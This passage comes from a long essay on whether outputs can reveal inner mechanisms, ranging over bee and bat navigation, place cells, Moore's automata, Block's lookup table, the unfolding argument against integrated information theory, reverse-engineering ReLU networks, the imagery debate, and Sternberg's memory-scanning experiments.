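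Path integration explains the opening flight but not the last one, because by then the bee's running total was wrong. The bee may instead have recognised a view and recalled the vector attached to it. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (2026) presents a flying robot that works this way. On a short learning flight, the robot trains a small neural network to turn what its camera sees into a distance and direction home, using path integration to supply the correct answers. Bees make similar flights before they forage. Vectors recalled from views could explain flights to the hive, but a bee that heads for the feeder would also need something like another set of views learned around the feeder, or the ability to add the vector from hive to feeder to its vector home.

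Menzel's group (Cheeseman et al., 2014) tried to rule out attached vectors by disrupting the bees' sun compass. A bee that steers by the sun uses an internal clock to allow for the sun's movement. The researchers anaesthetised bees for six hours, which slows or stops the clock. The sun's bearing changes by 15 degrees an hour on average, so a clock that stopped completely would put the compass out by about 90 degrees. A bee aiming for a hive 400 metres away would then end up nearly 570 metres from it. The treated bees' opening flights did turn to one side, but in the end they homed as well as untreated bees. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (Menzel, 2023) concludes that the bees must have found their way using structures on the ground whose positions relative to the hive they had learned.

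Cheung and colleagues replied that this doesn't establish that bees have a map. The argument works only if a bee can work out from the landscape where it is, but not which way to go. If a bee can recognise a place by a ditch and a field edge, it could also have stored "fly along the ditch", and a faulty clock would not affect that. Menzel's group had chosen a site where nothing on the skyline rose more than 2 degrees above the horizon, which makes it harder to navigate by matching panoramas. But the bees could still have learned headings relative to structures on the ground, which are the cues Menzel thinks they used.

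Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, had already built a simulated insect out of such parts, with a path integrator and a bank of separate landmark memories. A motivation network, which can favour foraging or going home, helps select the active memory, and the memories inhibit one another. The path integrator stores the insect's position, but the landmark memories have no access to it, so nothing in the system relates all the places to one another. The simulated insect still performs several feats that other researchers had attributed to a map. Those feats alone therefore can't settle whether bees have a map, though the simulation doesn't show that bees work the same way.

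*Navigation outside of the box* reports that bees also take short cuts between feeders they know from experience and feeders they have only learned about from another bee's dance. The dance conveys a vector, made up of a distance and a direction relative to the sun, so a bee that could add vectors as the ant does could work out the short cut. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* that walking bumblebees can store several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place.

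The dispute then becomes partly about what counts as a map. A list of vectors from the hive to every feeder is a list of coordinates with the hive at the origin. If a bee can add and subtract any of these vectors, it meets the usual definition of having a map, although the map may contain only five places and nothing in between. Bennett similarly objected that one definition of the cognitive map would also cover the snapshot model, which its inventors had meant as an alternative to a map. Researchers still dispute whether a bee that doesn't know its position can recover it from what it sees.

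Recent tracking studies show that insects rely heavily on habit. In the University of Freiburg's *Honey bees navigate more precisely than previously thought* (2026), a drone followed honeybees over farmland, and each bee kept very precisely to its own route. Freire, Oberweiser and colleagues (2025), in *How a salt pan ant Cataglyphis fortis navigates artificially complex environments*, report that individual desert ants also repeat their own routes, and suggest that similar sights trigger similar turns. But people with excellent mental maps also take the same route to work every day, so a fixed route is weak evidence against a map.

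### Young bats

Egyptian fruit bats fly much further than bees, to trees that stay in one place and bear fruit for weeks. Toledo, Shohami and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive map–based navigation in wild bats*, tracked 172 of them in northern Israel for a total of 3,449 nights. They also mapped the fruit trees across the study area, which covered 88,200 hectares (*Movement ecology bears fruits*, 2020). The bats rarely searched at random. They flew in long, straight lines to particular trees. Of the 9,218 recorded flights, 397 joined two known places that the researchers had not seen that bat fly between before.

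Toledo and colleagues compared the bats' tracks with simulated tracks, and with delayed copies of the same tracks, to look for regularities that a simpler rule would produce. Shohami (2021) explains in *How does the bat find the tree?* that a bat following a chain of landmarks would probably zigzag. Toledo's team also carried some bats to the edge of their foraging area, which should prevent path integration, and the bats flew back along new, straight lines.

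These bats had already been flying before the researchers caught them, so any of them might have flown its "new" short cut before. Harten and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by tagging 22 young bats before they had left the roost. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, considers this a brilliant solution to the problem of novelty, which had gone unsolved longer than any other. The young bats made 246 short cuts and direct returns from outside their home range. According to *Bats with maps?*, a flight counted as a short cut if at least half of it was more than 100 metres from anywhere the bat had been. This definition is a little generous, since the other half could be familiar. But the flights were almost as straight as the bats' regular commutes, and headed for the target from the start.

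The same account lists the evidence against other explanations. How straight the bats flew didn't depend on the wind, though it probably would have if they were following a smell. Their echolocation can detect a large tree only within about 50 metres. They didn't make the errors that path integration should cause, and Miller adds that many of the short cuts neither began nor ended at the roost.

Bennett's third condition is the hardest to meet. Miller thinks the bats may have used beacons visible from far away on some flights, and Harten and colleagues believe that bats judge their position from distant landmarks such as tall buildings. In an earlier experiment, fruit bats were released 84 kilometres from home. Those released inside a deep crater were lost at first, whereas those released on its rim flew straight home. So the bats need to see far. But a bat that can see the same towers from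 everywhere in its range might store one view for each tree and fly to reduce the mismatch between that view and what it currently sees, without relating the trees to one another. I would not expect such a crude method to produce such straight flights over many kilometres, but the tracks alone don't rule it out.

In *Acoustic cognitive map-based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024), researchers moved wild Kuhl's pipistrelles away from their roost and interfered with their sight, smell and magnetic sense. The bats could still work out where they were and fly several kilometres home by echolocation. Echolocation reaches only a short way ahead, so distant towers can't explain how they did it. An explanation like Cruse and Wehner's is still possible, in which the bat follows a chain of familiar echoes, each linked to a heading. But this would take a great many separate memories if the bat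 can start from anywhere.

### Recordings from the brain

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, that each fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Head-direction cells fire when the rat's head points a certain way, wherever the rat is. Together these cells could provide a coordinate system, with a heading, a measure of distance, and markers for particular places.

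Tolman's latent learning experiments showed that rats store something about a layout without reward, but they could not show whether it was a floor plan or a successor representation, which predicts where the rat is likely to go from each place. Recordings from place cells made it much more likely that a rat's brain represents places in a shared frame of reference. They did not fully rule out a successor representation, since a place cell's firing might also reflect where the rat usually goes next.

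The firing of a place cell does not show that the rat uses the cell to choose a path. Muir and Taube recorded head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular direction, in four rats in a small sunburst maze. Duvelle and Grieves report that the cells' preferred directions shifted by less than 1 degree on average between training and test, yet the rats' first choice was the short cut in only one of 16 sessions. Nobody has recorded place cells in this maze, and Duvelle and Grieves expect many would change where they fire once the new paths appeared.

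The order in which place cells fire is better evidence that rats use a map. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that, before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path towards it. This looks like planning, but the sequence may not cause the rat's choice. Experimenters can test for a cause by damaging the hippocampus, which impairs rats' ability to find a place from distant landmarks. Results from the sunburst maze are harder to interpret. Harley's rats chose evenly among the paths if they had lost the hippocampus before training, but still favoured the short cut if they lost it afterwards. However, her short cut was next to the old runway, and rats tend to choose the paths beside the runway anyway.

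Before anyone knew which neurons were involved, behavioural experiments had shown that ants take their directions from the sun, and the displaced ant's mistake had shown that they integrate their paths. Recordings then showed how an insect's brain can represent a heading. In fruit flies, a ring of neurons in the central complex has one patch of high activity, which moves around the ring as the fly turns, even in the dark. A path integrator needs a heading signal like this, among other parts.

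Whether insects also have a map is still open. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023) notes that nobody has found insect cells comparable to those in the mammalian hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, but adds that quite different cells might do the same job. It says these cells would have to let the insect recall the coordinates at which it saw a remembered view, and predict the view from those coordinates. The displaced bees may be recovering their coordinates from what they see, but they could fly home just as well without being able to predict what they will see on the way.

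## Can two systems behave alike in every situation and differ inside?

A bee that knows its coordinates and a bee that follows familiar ditches may fly home by the same path, but they should take different paths if released from a well-chosen site. Some internal differences would not show up in any such test. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs (or the same distribution of outputs, if chance is involved). It is easy to design two machines that are equivalent in this sense but differ inside.

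### Two ways to count pulses

A machine receives electrical pulses and displays whether the number so far is even or odd. The simplest design has two states, E and O, and each pulse switches it from one to the other. Another design counts modulo four, cycling through states 0, 1, 2 and 3. It displays "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3.

| Pulses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
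|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state machine | E | O | E | O | E | O | E |
| Four-state machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both display | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even |

A short proof covers every longer sequence. Call the machines "in step" if the two-state machine is in E while the other is in 0 or 2, or in O while the other is in 1 or 3. Machines that are in step show the same display. They start in step, at E and 0. If the two-state machine is in E and the other is in 0 or 2, a pulse moves them to O and to 1 or 3. If they are in O and in 1 or 3, a pulse moves them to E and to 2 or 0. So they stay in step after every pulse, and nobody who only sends pulses and reads the display can tell them apart.

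Someone who opens the four-state machine after six pulses can see that the count is not a multiple of four, which the two-state machine does not record. But the four-state machine does not use this extra information. Changing its state from 0 to 2 would leave every later display the same, while changing it from 0 to 1 would make every later display wrong.

### What the outputs do fix

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about such machines from outside. If some further input would produce different outputs after two input histories, those histories must leave the machine in different states. Two pulses and three pulses lead to different displays at once, so any machine that does this job needs at least two states. Two pulses and four pulses lead to the same displays whatever follows, so a machine can be in the same state after either. The smallest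 number of states a machine can have is the number of groups of histories it must keep apart. Only one machine, called the minimal machine, has exactly that many states, apart from differences in what the states are named.

There is a procedure for finding it, which *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) traces to David Huffman in 1954 and to Moore:

1. Put all the states with the same output in one group.
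2. If an input takes two members of a group to different groups, split them up.
3. Repeat until no group splits.

The four-state machine begins with the groups {0, 2} and {1, 3}. A pulse takes 0 and 2 to the same group, and likewise 1 and 3, so neither group splits and two states are enough. If the machine instead lights a lamp at every multiple of four, the groups begin as {0} and {1, 2, 3}. A pulse takes 3 to 0 but leaves 1 and 2 inside the larger group, so 3 splits off. The next pass separates 1 from 2, so this machine needs all four states.

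Moore's reasoning can show the minimum an animal must remember to behave as it does. If a junction looks and smells the same to a rat each time, but the rat turns left after coming from the north and right after coming from the south, something inside the rat must differ between the two cases. The difference could be its position on an internal map or just a trace of its last turn. The rat may also remember a great deal that never affects which way it goes.

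Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment would tell the two apart. For example, a parity machine that reverses its display at the millionth pulse looks normal to anyone who stops sooner. If the experimenter knows that neither of two machines has more than *n* states, some sequence of fewer than 2*n* inputs will reveal any difference in their behaviour. But no number of inputs will separate the two-state parity machine from the four-state one.

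### Super-Spartans and the lookup table

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about pain in *Brains and Behavior* (1963). He imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They would still admit to being in pain, so he also imagined people who feel pain but never talk about it and pretend not to know what the word means, and who therefore behave like people who have never felt it. If this story makes sense, pain can't simply be a disposition to pain behaviour. A behaviourist might answer that these people would scream if they lost their ideal of hiding pain, but that explains one mental state by mentioning another, which is the difficulty the umbrella example raised.

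Putnam's people have the mental state without the behaviour. Ned Block described the reverse case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine that behaves intelligently but, he thought, isn't intelligent. He was arguing against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever a judge types. Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. A judge can type only finitely many things in that time, so programmers could in principle list every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line.

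The machine would pass any test of that length. Block thought it displayed only its programmers' intelligence, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

A lookup table could also compute parity. If each second brings either a pulse or no pulse, the table for three seconds has eight entries, one for each possible sequence. It is the opposite extreme from the minimal machine because it keeps every history separate, even when the differences never affect the output. The table also works only up to a time limit, here three seconds, whereas the two-state machine can run forever.

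### How far does the reply from size go?

Each further second doubles the size of the table. For 300 seconds it needs 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The two-state machine does the same job with one bit of memory. Stuart Shieber (2007) and Scott Aaronson (2011) both base a reply to Block on this kind of growth. If a system behaves well and we know it is far too small to hold the table, we can infer that it produces its behaviour some other way, which we could not infer from the behaviour alone.

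A table with one entry for each atom in the universe would cover about one in 20 billion of the possible 300-second sequences. An experimenter who picked sequences at random would almost never pick one in the table, so a device that relied on the table would have to guess, with about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. A device that fits on a desk and gets all 20 right is almost certainly exploiting some regularity in the task.

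Block foresaw the objection that his machine would need more atoms than exist, and answered that it only has to be logically possible. That answer works against anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, since one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But it is a poor answer to anyone who treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because we can draw conclusions from evidence without ruling out explanations that are physically impossible.

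In animal experiments, however, the tables are usually small. A rat that passes ten junctions, with one of two signs at each, could see 1,024 different sequences of signs, and its brain may well have room to store an entry for each. Size also doesn't help us choose between mechanisms that are all compact. The two-state and four-state machines are both tiny, and "walk towards the lamp" takes up less room than a map. The reply from size works best when an animal copes with more situations than it could have stored separately and when no short list of rules would cover them. Few experimenters have shown that both conditions hold.

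### Unfolding a brain

Researchers on consciousness have been arguing about a related case since 2019. A recurrent network contains loops, so that a unit's activity can return to affect it later. In a feedforward network, signals travel in one direction only. A single recurrent unit can keep track of parity by combining its previous state with the new input:

*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁ ⊕ *x*ₜ,

where *x*ₜ is 1 if there is a pulse at time *t*, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the unit starts at 0, its first three steps are

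*p*₁ = *x*₁,  *p*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *x*₂,  *p*₃ = *p*₂ ⊕ *x*₃.

An engineer can build a separate unit for each of these steps and connect them in a row without loops. The row gives the same answer after three seconds. Each further second requires another unit, so this kind of feedforward copy matches the original only for a limited time.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, applied this to theories on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another. Their main target was integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi developed. IIT identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure and measures its amount by a number, Φ. A purely feedforward network has a Φ of zero and so is never conscious, while Doerig and colleagues take any recurrent network to have a Φ above zero. IIT was an obvious target because its mathematics gives definite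 verdicts, and because its defenders had already accepted that two systems could do the same things and differ in consciousness. The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ties to people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems, except by measuring their internal workings.
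4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some measurement of the brain indicates consciousness, because the brain's role in consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

Suppose someone replaces a brain with a feedforward copy, which keeps describing what it sees and hears exactly as before. If the copy is conscious, integrated information theory (IIT) is false. If IIT's defenders insist that the copy isn't conscious, no experiment could support them, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is then outside science.

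Conversely, one can make a feedforward network's Φ as high as one likes without changing its outputs. One inserts a device with a high Φ that applies a reversible function *g* to the signals, then adds feedforward units that cancel *g* by applying its inverse, *g*⁻¹. With the right device, one could build a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

Doerig and colleagues concede that feedforward networks often need many more neurons than recurrent ones. Brains may be recurrent because they have to fit inside skulls. A high Φ could then be a useful sign of consciousness in humans without being identical to it. This seems to support the reply from size, since a feedforward brain might be as impossible to build as Block's table.

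Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, describe two circuits that each control a tollbooth, lifting its barrier after eight quarters. Each circuit has three bits of memory, and the eight states of one match the eight states of the other one to one. In the first circuit, information passes between the components in a single direction, as in an ordinary binary counter, where each digit depends only on itself and the lower digits. For the second, Hanson and Walker assigned the binary labels to the eight states at random, and the resulting circuit contains feedback between its components. The two tollbooths behave identically, but Φ is zero in the first circuit and above zero in the second. Because each component in the first circuit stores its own bit, that circuit can keep counting coins forever.

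### Substitution and the functionalist reply

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem extends well beyond IIT. To test a theory of consciousness, an experimenter uses it to predict someone's experience from what is happening inside them, then compares the prediction with the experience inferred separately from their report. If the experimenter substitutes a system that gives the same report but differs inside, so that the theory predicts an incompatible experience, the experience inferred from the report stays the same. Either the theory has made at least one false prediction, or the inference from the report was wrong.

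If internal data can vary independently of reports, such a substitution exists for every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel prove that, in that case, either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is already false. If a theory instead equates consciousness with whatever information a system can report, its predictions can never disagree with the reports. Unless such a theory is already false, no possible experiment could refute it.

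Calling a theory false because of a system that nobody has tested is odd, and the conclusion holds only if we trust that system's reports. Kleiner and Hoel think it would be a mistake to avoid the conclusion by trusting only human reports, because an animal acting as if in pain would then not be evidence against a theory that predicted it felt none. They also suspect that substitutions are possible within a human brain, especially if experimenters interfere with it.

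Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, however those parts are built. Doerig and colleagues think that functionalist theories escape the unfolding argument. For instance, global workspace theory ties consciousness to broadcasting information to many specialised processes. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward network that does this by copying the information from each layer to the next. Ganesh (2021) makes a similar reply to Kleiner and Hoel in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, arguing that a substitution damages a theory only if it changes the theory's prediction. After seven coins, one tollbooth circuit is in state 100 and the other is in state 111, but both states play the same role, so a functionalist makes the same prediction for both.

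This works for the tollbooths because their states match one to one. It works less well for the parity machines, where E corresponds to both 0 and 2. A functionalist might count the difference between 0 and 2 as part of the four-state machine's organisation. But then a substitution could change that organisation without changing any output, a problem functionalism was supposed to avoid. Or the functionalist might ignore the difference and consider just the minimal machine. That machine depends only on input-output behaviour, however, so Block's table would also qualify until its entries ran out. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) similarly argues that if a global workspace is purely a matter of function, a giant lookup table could implement one, and she asks which behaviours would show that it did.

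### The defence of causal structure

Albantakis, who works on IIT, accepts the mathematics behind the unfolding argument. Two systems can share all their outputs, and even all the transitions between their overall states, while their components interact in very different ways. According to IIT, consciousness depends on those interactions. She objects that the argument neglects first-person experience. Healthy adults can check their reports against what they experience, and a substituted system's reports would lack this support.

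She therefore wants to test theories on people, whose experience is hardly in doubt, and then extend the best theory to other systems. For example, IIT can explain why the cerebellum doesn't contribute to experience although it has more neurons than the cortex. The cerebellum is modular and mostly feedforward. IIT also predicts that silent neurons may contribute to experience if their connections still work, and researchers are testing this. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises another defence, that what we know about the inside of a human is a legitimate reason to trust a human's reports over those of a black box.

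Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT makes consciousness independent of everything measurable, including reports. They argue that we could then no longer trust what people say about their experience, even though IIT's own axioms rest on such reports. This inference seems too quick. A thermometer painted to show 20 degrees would agree with a working one whenever the room was at 20 degrees, but that is no reason to distrust the working one. IIT's defenders can likewise say that reports match experience in human brains, even if someone could build a system in which they didn't.

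But the defence also has a weakness. Each of us can check only our own reports, so we have to trust other people's by analogy, and other people resemble us in causal structure, function and biology. To judge whether a feedforward copy is conscious, we have to know which of these resemblances matters, and we can't easily learn that from experiments on ordinary humans, because they resemble us in all three ways.

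In 2025 Albantakis described the unfolding argument as still under debate, and in 2026 Klatzmann and Doerig called the dispute polarised and potentially unsolvable. Klatzmann and Doerig also apply a similar argument to the view that only living things can be conscious. They think this view is testable if biology matters because it allows some special kind of information processing, since its defenders can say which kind and look for its effects. But if biology matters even though a machine could do all the same processing, they think the view is untestable, for the same reason as in their brain chip example. In a real case close to that example, a blind patient reported simple visual percepts when researchers stimulated the patient's visual cortex through implanted electrodes. Someone who holds the untestable version would have to wonder whether the patient really saw anything.

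If two theories of consciousness predict the same reports from every system, collecting more reports can't decide between them. Reports can still refute a theory that wrongly predicts when people will say they saw something. This limit doesn't imply that feedforward copies are conscious, or that functionalism is true. As Klatzmann and Doerig accept, a claim may be correct even if no experiment can test it.

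The fourth premise of the unfolding argument also applies only to consciousness, not to internal models. Anyone who opens the four-state counter and watches it go through four states learns that it counts modulo four, which they could never have learned from its display.

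## What can outputs reveal when part of the mechanism is known?

If an observer knew that the manufacturer of a parity machine never uses more states than a job requires, she could infer from the display that the machine has two states. An observer who makes an assumption about the mechanism can use outputs to answer a question that outputs alone could not answer, but the answer is only as reliable as the assumption.

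### One artificial neuron

Engineers build artificial neural networks from simple units. A common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, multiplies its input by a weight and adds a constant, called the bias. If the result is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. A second weight then multiplies whatever the unit passes on. Suppose an observer knows that a device contains a single unit of this kind but doesn't know its numbers, which are

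f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 4).

| Input x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The output stays at zero until x = 2, then rises by 6 for each increase of 1 in x. An observer who assumes there is one unit can find the kink and the slope from two measurements. The outputs at x = 3 and x = 4 give a slope of 6, and the line through them reaches zero at x = 2. Without that assumption, infinitely many curves would fit the same two points.

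She still can't recover the weights 2 and 3, because the slope reveals only their product. A unit with weights 1 and 6 gives the same output for every input:

6·max(0, x − 2) = 3·max(0, 2x − 4).

Multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number does not change the output. The assumption that there is only one unit also matters, because two identical units with incoming weight 2, bias −4 and outgoing weight 1.5 would together produce the same outputs as one unit with the same incoming weight and bias and an outgoing weight of 3.

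### Recovering a whole network

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a similar result for networks with many units in several layers. For many of these networks, the outputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and all the weights and biases, up to rescaling units and reordering them within a layer. Neither change affects the outputs, as long as each reordered unit keeps its own connections.

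A network with two inputs illustrates why this is possible. Each pair of inputs is a point on a plane, and each unit in the first layer switches on along a straight line, where the output has a crease like the kink at x = 2. Creases from units in later layers bend where they cross an earlier unit's crease, because the earlier unit's contribution changes there. The bends therefore show which units come earlier, and how sharply a crease bends depends on the weight between the two units.

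The theorem requires every crease to show up in the output, and the creases of any two connected units to cross somewhere. It also allows for exceptions so rare that someone choosing weights at random would almost never hit on one. Failures of the crossing condition are not rare in this sense. Take a unit in the second layer whose output is

max(0, 3 − max(0, x) + w·max(0, x − 5)).

The unit that w connects to is inactive until x passes 5, and by then the second-layer unit has already switched off. When x is above 5, the sum inside the brackets is 3 − x + w(x − 5), which is negative for any w up to 1. The outputs are therefore the same whether w is 1, 0 or −50, so they can't reveal which value it has. Similarly, an accurate layout in a rat's brain makes no difference to its behaviour if the rat steers only by a lamp.

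Rolnick and Körding tested their method on small networks, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits. They recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very little error. However, they sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights. They acknowledge that a designer could defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs.

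How much the outputs reveal about a network also depends on the kind of unit it uses. Rolnick and Körding cite a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman about networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of the ReLU. Rescaling one of these units changes the outputs, but reversing the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights and its bias does not, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). An observer who mistook a tanh network for a ReLU network would misjudge what she could learn from its outputs.

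These results concern the whole function, which corresponds to an agent's full policy. Two papers examine whether part of the function is enough to identify the network. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two networks that agree on a particular set of inputs must be the same up to reordering and rescaling. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) considers when finitely many samples are enough, as two samples were for the single unit.

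The details that outputs leave undetermined in these cases matter little to anyone looking for an internal model. If a unit's activity rises with the distance to food, it still does when all its values are doubled. But someone who has recovered every weight knows only what she could have learned by opening the machine, and she still has to find out whether any of its states represent states of the world. Other theorems address the separate problem of recovering the environment's dynamics from an agent's policy.

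### The width of a language model's last layer

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. It calculates the scores as *W***h**, where **h** is the list of D numbers in its last hidden layer and *W* is a table of weights with D columns and one row for each of the V tokens. Every list of scores the model can produce therefore lies in a space of at most D dimensions, even though each list has V entries.

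A model's raw scores can reveal the width of its last hidden layer, meaning how many numbers that layer contains. Suppose there are three tokens and the layer has a single number. Each list of scores must then be a multiple of one fixed list, such as (2, −1, 3), so the model might produce (4, −2, 6) but never (4, 2, 6). With two numbers in the layer, the scores could cover a plane. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states this as a theorem and adds that the dimension of the space the scores span equals the width only if the weights have full rank, meaning that no column is redundant. Otherwise the dimension is smaller, so the scores establish only a minimum width, much as Moore's argument establishes a minimum number of states.

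Researchers first studied this fact as a limit on what a model can express. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the last layer is too narrow for the language, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some context, whatever its weights. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) adds that the narrow layer also distorts the signals that train the rest of the network. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) looks at scores over whole sequences of tokens and finds, without inspecting the weights, that these also have fewer independent dimensions than they could.

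None of this reveals what the layer represents. Knowing its width is a bit like knowing how many neurons a rat has in its hippocampus. That count limits the map the rat could store there, but we can't tell from it whether the rat stores one.

### Pictures or propositions?

Psychologists know much less about the parts of a mind than engineers know about the parts of a network. In the 1970s, psychologists argued about whether the mind stores an imagined scene as something like a picture, in a spatial array of points, or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the knight attacks the king". Everyone in the dispute accepted that people have the experience of imagery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes from the picture-like representations that might underlie it.

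In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour could not settle whether mental images are stored as pictures. One objection to pictures was that people who forget part of a scene tend to forget something meaningful, such as a lamp, whereas a damaged photograph might lose any patch. Anderson described a picture theory that avoids this objection. In his example, a chess position is stored as several overlapping pictures that each show a meaningful group of pieces, with links between them and verbal labels attached. Someone who lost one of these pictures would lose a meaningful part of the position.

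The same can be done in the other direction. Suppose that people take longer to recognise a shape the further they have to turn it in their heads. This seems to favour a mental picture that rotates. But take a three-by-three grid with dots in the top left and top middle squares. A propositional theory stores the sentences "there is a dot at row 1, column 1" and "there is a dot at row 1, column 2". To turn the shape clockwise by a right angle, the mind replaces each row *r* and column *c* according to the rule

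(r, c) → (c, 4 − r),

which gives dots at (1, 3) and (2, 3), exactly where they would be in a rotated picture. With a finer grid, the theorist can have the mind rewrite the sentences a few degrees at a time, and then a larger turn will take longer here too.

More generally, if every picture corresponds to exactly one set of propositions, a propositional theory can include a copy of any process that works on pictures. The copied process translates the propositions into a picture, applies the original process, and translates the result back. The change in the assumed process then offsets the change in the assumed format, just as tripling a unit's outgoing weight offsets dividing its incoming weight and bias by three. Anderson concluded that nobody can test a claim about format without also specifying the processes that use it. He thought criteria such as parsimony and efficiency might show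 whether people have separate codes for visual and verbal information. But he did not think anyone could establish whether a representation is pictorial or propositional without decisive physiological data.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support his conclusions. One fallacy he found was the assumption that the states of rival theories correspond one to one. This is a good objection. "The cup is beside the plate" doesn't specify which side the cup is on, but a picture of the two has to show it on one side or the other. If someone remembers that the cup was beside the plate but not which side, a theory that allows only pictures has difficulty explaining this. A theory that also allows verbal labels, like the one Anderson defended, can explain it.

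Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit just because it can account for the data that supported images. A theory that could have explained response times that rose, fell or stayed level as the angle of rotation increased gains little support when they rise. The same objection applies to some picture theories. The idea that the mind uses pictures doesn't imply that it turns them gradually, so a picture theorist who predicts longer times for larger turns is also assuming something about the process.

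Zenon Pylyshyn, who favoured propositions, agreed with Anderson that a theory must specify a representation together with a process. But he held psychological theories to a standard he called strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same answers to the same questions, and strongly equivalent if they also reach those answers by the same steps, using the same basic operations. A child who adds 7 and 5 by counting up from 7 is weakly equivalent to one who remembers that the answer is 12. If the first child takes longer to add 7 and 9 than 7 and 5, and the second doesn't, that is evidence that they are not strongly equivalent.

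Response times are behaviour, so a theorist who is free to invent any basic operation can also match them. Pylyshyn therefore needed a way to tell which operations are basic in people. He proposed that if people's beliefs about a task change the pattern of their responses, that pattern can't come from fixed machinery alone. For instance, people take longer to shift their attention between two places on an imagined map when the places are further apart. Pylyshyn suspected that they were acting out what they knew about looking across real maps, in which case the times would be little evidence about the format of the image.

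### Thirty-eight milliseconds per digit

Psychologists had already used response times to investigate a simpler process. In Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, eight students each saw between one and six digits, one at a time. Two seconds later came a warning signal and then a test digit, and they pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it hadn't. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so their answers revealed almost nothing about how they searched. Their times were more informative. With *s* digits in memory, the average response took about

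397 + 38*s* milliseconds,

or 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same list for many trials, and each digit again added about 38 milliseconds.

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at 25 to 30 a second. This is about four times as fast as people can say digits to themselves, so it can't be the silent rehearsal his subjects reported. He also inferred that they don't stop when they find a match. If they did, a match in a list of five would take three comparisons on average, while a test digit that wasn't in the list would take all five. Response times for "yes" answers would then rise about half as steeply with list length as those for "no" answers, but the two rose at nearly the same rate. Sternberg suggested that people continue after a match because stopping to check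 for one after each comparison might take longer than finishing the list.

He considered whether people might instead make all the comparisons at once. Response times could still rise with longer lists, because the person has to wait for the slowest comparison. Suppose each comparison takes a random time with an average of *m*, and follows the exponential distribution, in which a comparison is always equally likely to finish in the next moment. The average wait for the slowest of *n* independent comparisons is

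m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

A second digit adds *m*/2, but a sixth digit adds only *m*/6, so the curve flattens. Sternberg's data lay close to a straight line, and he showed that response times rose too steeply for any parallel process with independent comparison times.

### How a parallel process can look serial

This left out parallel processes whose comparisons slow one another down. A pump running at a constant rate takes the same time to fill six equal buckets whether it fills them one at a time or all at once. Similarly, if a mind shares a fixed capacity among simultaneous comparisons, its response times can also rise in a straight line as the number of comparisons grows.

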